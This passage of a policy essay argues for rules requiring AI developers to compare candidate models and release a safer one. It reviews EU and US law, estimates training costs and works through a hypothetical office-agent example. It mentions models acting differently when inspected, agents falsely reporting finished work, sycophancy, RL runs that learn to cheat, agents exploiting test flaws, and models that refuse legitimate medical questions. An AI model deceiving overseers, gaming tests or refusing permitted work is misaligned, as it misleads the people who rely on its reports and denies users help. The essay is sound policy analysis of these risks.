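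Chemical hazards are also easier to observe than those of language models. A plant can weigh the solvent it buys and measure what it releases, but a language model may behave differently during an inspection. Substitution can still go wrong with chemicals. The EPA warns that a new process may bring hazards that the original analysis missed. A developer that replaces one model with another takes the same risk with less reliable measurements.

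Some features of these laws would be easy to copy. Massachusetts has certified planners approve each search, so the state doesn't have to review hundreds of confidential plans. Outside evaluators could do the same for AI developers. Fees could pay for a public laboratory that tests safer training methods and shares the results, which would help small developers most. The EPA would also require companies with new processes to report which safer designs they considered and why they rejected them. The agency expects the best opportunities for safer design to come early in the design of a process. For a language model, that would mean starting the search before the final training run, while changing the training recipe is still practical.

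California's method of listing a product together with a hazard could also make a duty to search for safer models manageable. For example, a regulator might list chatbots for teenagers together with encouragement of self-harm, and require developers to compare candidate models on that harm alone. But the regulator would have to work much faster than California did. The state's rules took effect in October 2013, and its first listing, of children's sleeping mats containing certain flame retardants, took effect only in July 2017.

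## Frontier AI rules and the cost of adding a search duty

None of the main AI safety rules in Europe or the United States yet requires developers to look for a safer model. They require a developer to assess the model it plans to release, reduce the risks it finds and report what it did. Suppose a developer has two equally capable candidate models, one that deceives users in 5% of conversations and one that does so in 1%. If the developer judges both risks acceptable, it can generally release the more deceptive one without telling anyone about the other.

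### What the European rules require

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a duty to search. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Providers must also test their systems against measures and thresholds they defined beforehand, and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

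A regulator could try to derive a duty to search from the phrase about feasibility. If an equally good candidate does less harm, then reducing the risk is feasible, and a provider that never compared candidates can hardly know what was feasible. But the article doesn't mention comparing models, and the test of acceptable risk seems to let a provider stop once the risk is low enough. The final text is also less strict than an earlier draft, which would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible.

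Courts won't resolve this soon, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, the law firm CMS explains. The National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the standalone uses, so the first European cases could arise in the fields that Black and colleagues' proposal covers.

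The models behind chatbots come under different rules. *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk that the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and test the models, including by simulating attacks.

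Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to define measurable levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing. A developer that signs the Code agrees not to release a model until its risks are acceptable. The European Commission notes that this chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

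The Code compares models in one place, under the heading "similarly safe or safer models", but the comparison serves a different purpose. The developer starts with a reference model that has passed the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. A new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
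2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. The developer has no reason to believe that it is materially riskier.

The developer may then skip the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise calls for. This status saves work on a model the developer has already chosen, but does not require the developer to look for a safer one. Under the second condition, a lack of ability also counts as a sign of safety. A candidate that was more honest than the reference model but much better at hacking would probably not qualify on cyberattack risk.

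But a search would fit easily into the Code's procedures. Signatories already agree to run light tests at set points during development, so they should have safety scores for several checkpoints. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a report with a description of the versions they are releasing, the test results and an explanation of how they decided to release them. The Code does not expressly require information about the candidates they rejected, but the AI Office could ask for it in the same report.

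### What the American rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks (California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

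Neither law requires developers to compare candidate models. Both also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as certain ways of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that harmed users one at a time through flattery would probably fall outside both definitions.

Either law could still lead to a search duty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the commitments in a developer's California framework are legally binding, so a developer that promised to compare candidate models would have to do it. New York's law lets the state's Department of Financial Services issue regulations. It is uncertain whether those regulations could require a search, but the department could at least ask developers how they chose among candidate models.

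Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants federal law to go much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five parts, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block both training and release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A model that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety could not go ahead.

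The last part is a minimum standard like the one OpenAI applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, and a developer could choose any model that met it. The waiting period would leave time for a search but would not require one. None of this is close to becoming law, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Amodei would also preserve existing liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that companies should pay for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with AI legislation. A court might find that a developer failed to exercise reasonable care if it ignored a safer candidate model in its own files.

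| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement | Does it require comparing candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Reduce risks as far as technically feasible, to an acceptable level | Arguably, but not expressly |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Test the model, mitigate risks, report incidents | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; safety chapter dated July 2025 | Release only if risks are acceptable | No, but a comparison can reduce testing |
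| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Only if the developer's framework promises it |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Only if the developer's framework promises it |
| Amodei's outline | Not law | Outside testing, with power to block a model | No |

### What one more candidate costs

Developers rarely publish what each stage of training costs, but the threshold in the state laws makes a rough estimate possible. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which is about right for Nvidia's H100. The smallest model that counts as a frontier model then takes

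10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

or about $139 million. Assume too that pretraining uses 80% of the operations, reinforcement learning 19%, and a final round of fine-tuning 1%. These shares are only illustrative, since they differ from model to model. The table shows what one more candidate would cost, including any later stages that the developer would have to repeat.

| What the developer changes | Extra training cost | Time on 50,000 chips |
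|---|---|---|
| Instructions or sampling settings | None | None |
| Choice of saved checkpoint | Almost none | None |
| Final fine-tuning | $1.4 million | 14 hours |
| Last tenth of reinforcement learning | $4.0 million | 40 hours |
| All reinforcement learning | $28 million | 12 days |
| Pretraining | $139 million | 58 days |

Training with ten times as many operations would cost ten times as much, and newer chips would do the same work for less. Reinforcement learning may cost more than its share of operations suggests, because the model writes long answers during training and uses the chips less efficiently. The ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. For the price of one new pretraining run, this developer could repeat its final fine-tuning 100 times.

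The easiest changes can improve safety, but perhaps not by much. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's failures to report obstacles. However, when GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI first changed the system prompt and still had to withdraw the model. Sampling settings, which control how varied a model's answers are, can make its refusals more consistent without making it more honest. Checkpoints from late in the same training run tend to resemble each other, so they offer little choice unless an unwanted behavior developed partway through.

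Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning look like the best places to search. In SecureBio's tests, variants of a single checkpoint refused between 2.1% and 100% of dangerous requests, and some of Jose and Stastny's reinforcement learning runs learned to cheat while others did not. A new pretraining run can also change how often a model fails, but few harms would justify an extra $139 million. Repeating only the last 1% of pretraining would cost about $1.1 million, plus another $28 million for the later stages. A duty to search should therefore normally cover only post-training.

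The developer also needs to test every candidate. Suppose it gives each one 10,000 capability questions, with answers averaging 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and 4,000 safety tasks averaging 50,000 tokens. At $20 per million tokens, the total of 300 million would cost $6,000. The evaluators' time would cost far more. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and ten evaluators who each cost $500,000 a year would cost $400,000 for 20 days.

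The developer can avoid most of this expense by running quick automated tests on every candidate and fully evaluating only the baseline and the most promising alternative. The baseline would have needed a full evaluation anyway.

### What else the money could buy

Simply repeating a stage and keeping the safest result is a poor use of money when the stage is expensive. Suppose the rate of some harm follows a bell curve across reinforcement learning runs, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the developer can measure it perfectly. On average, the safer of two runs will have a rate of 4.4%, and the safest of five will have a rate of 3.8%. The first repeat lowers the expected rate by 0.56 points at a cost of $28 million, while the fourth lowers it by only 0.13 points at the same cost.

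Training directly for safety changes the average result, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a lucky run. If a $1.4 million change to the fine-tuning halved the rate to 2.5%, it would lower the rate more than four repeats of reinforcement learning costing $111 million would. In the experiments on language models, changes to the training recipe also usually had larger effects than changes of seed. A developer that tries several safety methods and compares the results is also searching, so a search duty should count this work and encourage it over random retraining.

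Money should go to better tests before either. At the prices above, a safety task costs about $1 to run, so one more fine-tuned candidate costs as much as 1.4 million more tasks. Few developers would need that many. It is harder to write tasks that resemble real use and that a model does not recognise as tests, and this takes skilled people. Until a developer has such tasks, adding candidates mainly creates more opportunities to choose the wrong one.

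Safeguards around the model can reduce some harms faster than a search could. A filter that caught 80% of harmful answers would cut a 5% rate to 1%, whichever candidate the developer chose. Filters work best when a single answer is clearly dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon. They are much less likely to detect that an agent has falsely reported finishing a task, because the report looks normal. Attackers can also get around filters, and then only the model's own behaviour can prevent harm. For the most serious harms, a developer therefore needs both safeguards and a search.

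The search may become cheaper if AI agents can do the work of safety researchers. A developer could have agents invent hundreds of training methods, try them on small models, and pay to train full-sized models with only the best few. This would save researchers' time and avoid many failed attempts, but the full-sized training runs and careful evaluations would cost as much as before. It is uncertain how well methods developed on small models would carry over to frontier models. Agents also need a score to optimize, so they can help least with harms that nobody knows how to measure. An agent that tries hundreds of methods against one test may find a method that exploits the test's flaws, so the developer should hide the final test from it.

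### The terms of a workable rule

The table sets out the terms that a rule would need and how they might apply to a developer about to release an AI agent for office work, trained at the costs estimated above. The developer and the regulator should settle the first six terms before anyone sees the results, because otherwise the developer could choose terms that favour its baseline.

| Term | What it settles | In the example |
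|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The model the developer would release without a further search | Candidate A |
| Capability measure and margin | When two models count as equally good | 10,000 office tasks; a loss of up to 1.5 points |
| Named harms | What the developer compares, and how far one harm may rise as another falls | False reports of finished work; agreeing with users who are wrong; neither may rise by more than 1 point |
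| Minimum search | How many candidates, and of what kind | Five, including at least one trained with a published safety method |
| Stopping point | When the developer may stop | After five candidates, or when extra training reaches 5% of the original cost |
| Fresh tests | How to check that the winner was not just lucky | 2,000 new tasks for each harm |
| Records | What the developer must keep | All scores and decisions for five years; the rejected models for one year |
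| Reviewer | Who checks the search | An independent evaluator with access to all five models |

The search ends when its budget runs out because the statistical rule for ending a search assumes random retraining, but engineers designed these candidates deliberately. A regulator could set a larger budget for a more serious harm. The EEOC took this approach in principle in 1971, when it tied the amount an employer was expected to spend to the size of the disparity.

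The developer trains its candidates and runs the first round of tests, with 2,000 tasks for each harm.

| Candidate | How it differs from the baseline | Capability | False reports | Agreeing with wrong users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Baseline | 71.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| B | An earlier checkpoint of the final fine-tuning | 71.4% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| C | Fine-tuned on examples of accurate reports | 70.4% | 3.2% | 7.9% |
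| D | Fine-tuned on users' ratings of honesty | 70.6% | 2.9% | 12.5% |
| E | Last tenth of reinforcement learning repeated, with a penalty for cheating | 68.2% | 1.5% | 6.0% |

E does the least harm, but its capability score is 2.8 points below the baseline's, which is outside the margin. D makes very few false reports, but it also fails because it agrees much more often with users who are wrong. B improves by half a point, but chance often produces larger differences with 2,000 tasks.

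That leaves C, whose measured loss of capability is 0.6 points. If A and C get different results on about a tenth of the office tasks, that figure is accurate to within roughly 0.6 points either way. C's true loss is therefore probably no more than 1.2 points, which is inside the margin. This test would not have been precise enough for a margin of half a point, so a regulator should check how precisely developers can measure capability before setting the margin.

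In the fresh tests, A makes 116 false reports in 2,000 tasks and C makes 74. The improvement has shrunk from 2.8 percentage points to 2.1, as one would expect when the first score was partly luck, but chance is still unlikely to explain it. C's rate of agreeing with wrong users has not changed noticeably. The developer must now release C or convince the reviewer that it has a good reason not to.

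The three new training runs cost $6.8 million, about 5% of the cost of the original training. If none of the candidates had passed, the developer could have released A, because it would have done what the rule required. If the margin had been three points, the developer would have had to release E, giving up 2.8 points of capability to avoid three-quarters of the false reports. Many customers might prefer that, but the regulator would be overriding the developer's decision about how useful its product should be. The regulator would need a stronger reason to require E than to require C.

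Other proposals already call for outside reviewers, who could check a developer's search for safer models at the same time as their other work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Under the Frontier Act, a federal bill, licensed outside bodies would assess whether a very large developer's framework and mitigations were adequate, according to the text published by Representative Trahan's office.

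Keeping records creates a security risk because the developer has to store the rejected models, not just their seeds and recipes, and someone could steal them. Samwald and colleagues propose that developers encrypt every stored copy of an unreleased model and keep an inventory of the copies. A one-year limit on storage would give reviewers time to repeat the tests without developers keeping dozens of unreleased models indefinitely. New York's law already requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years.

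### Delay and competition

According to Parekh, Amodei considers six weeks a long time because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. A rule that added six weeks to every release would therefore meet strong resistance.

The search in the example would take much less. The three training runs would occupy 50,000 chips for under three days. The first round of tests might take another week, and the full evaluation of C could run alongside the one that A needed anyway. A rule that covered every large developer would not put any of them behind its American rivals. But it would not slow Chinese developers, which is a good reason to keep the minimum search short. Requiring several full repeats of reinforcement learning would be much harder to defend, unless testing had already found a grave problem that cheaper changes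 could not fix.

### Small developers

The $500 million revenue threshold in both state laws should exempt most start-ups from the heaviest obligations, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the burden. Their concern is reasonable, because a smaller model costs less to train, but a month of ten evaluators' time costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one.

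Below the threshold, a lighter duty could require a developer only to compare the candidates it had already made and keep a short record of why it chose one. The Code similarly lets small companies report in less detail and ask the AI Office for help. A public laboratory funded by fees, as in Massachusetts, could run the tests for these companies. But no exemption should depend on revenue alone, since a company with few customers can still have a very dangerous model.

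### Searches designed to find nothing

A developer that wanted to release its baseline model could train four candidates it knew would fail, file the results and claim to have searched. Upstart's monitor had a similar worry about elaborate testing.

Requiring at least one candidate to use a published safety method makes this harder, because the reviewer can compare the result with what other developers have achieved. The reviewer could also choose one of the candidates and pick the fresh test tasks. If the search was part of a developer's framework, lying about it would risk a fine, since both state laws require developers to follow their frameworks and New York's expressly forbids misleading statements about them.

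Honest developers have a different reason to search badly, since a plaintiff could use the records of a good search against them. The Code states that a report of a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and a search rule could similarly provide that training a safer candidate is not in itself evidence of fault. The rule should not protect a developer that found such a candidate, had no good reason to reject it and released the more harmful model anyway. That limit would be consistent with Amodei's position that compliance alone should not protect a company from liability.

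### Harms that trade off

Candidate D shows how reducing one harm can increase another. The example's limit on increases deals with this in the same way as the Upstart monitor's rules on trade-offs between groups, but only for harms the regulator has named. If the regulator had named only false reports, D would have counted as the safest model within the margin, and the developer would have had to release it.

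Naming a few harms for the comparison and then testing the winner much more broadly before release would work better than naming every harm. A full list would make the search unmanageable, and with enough tests almost any candidate would do worse than the baseline on at least one. The Code already calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, so the winner would go through it anyway. If that testing found a serious new problem, the developer could keep the baseline and explain why.

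Excessive caution is one of the harms to check for. A model that refuses every question about viruses will appear very safe on a test of dangerous biology, but it cannot help a doctor treat viral infections. Samwald and colleagues call for methods that reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A regulator can guard against excessive caution by including legitimate medical questions in the capability measure. A candidate that became safer only by refusing to help would then score too low to count as equally capable.
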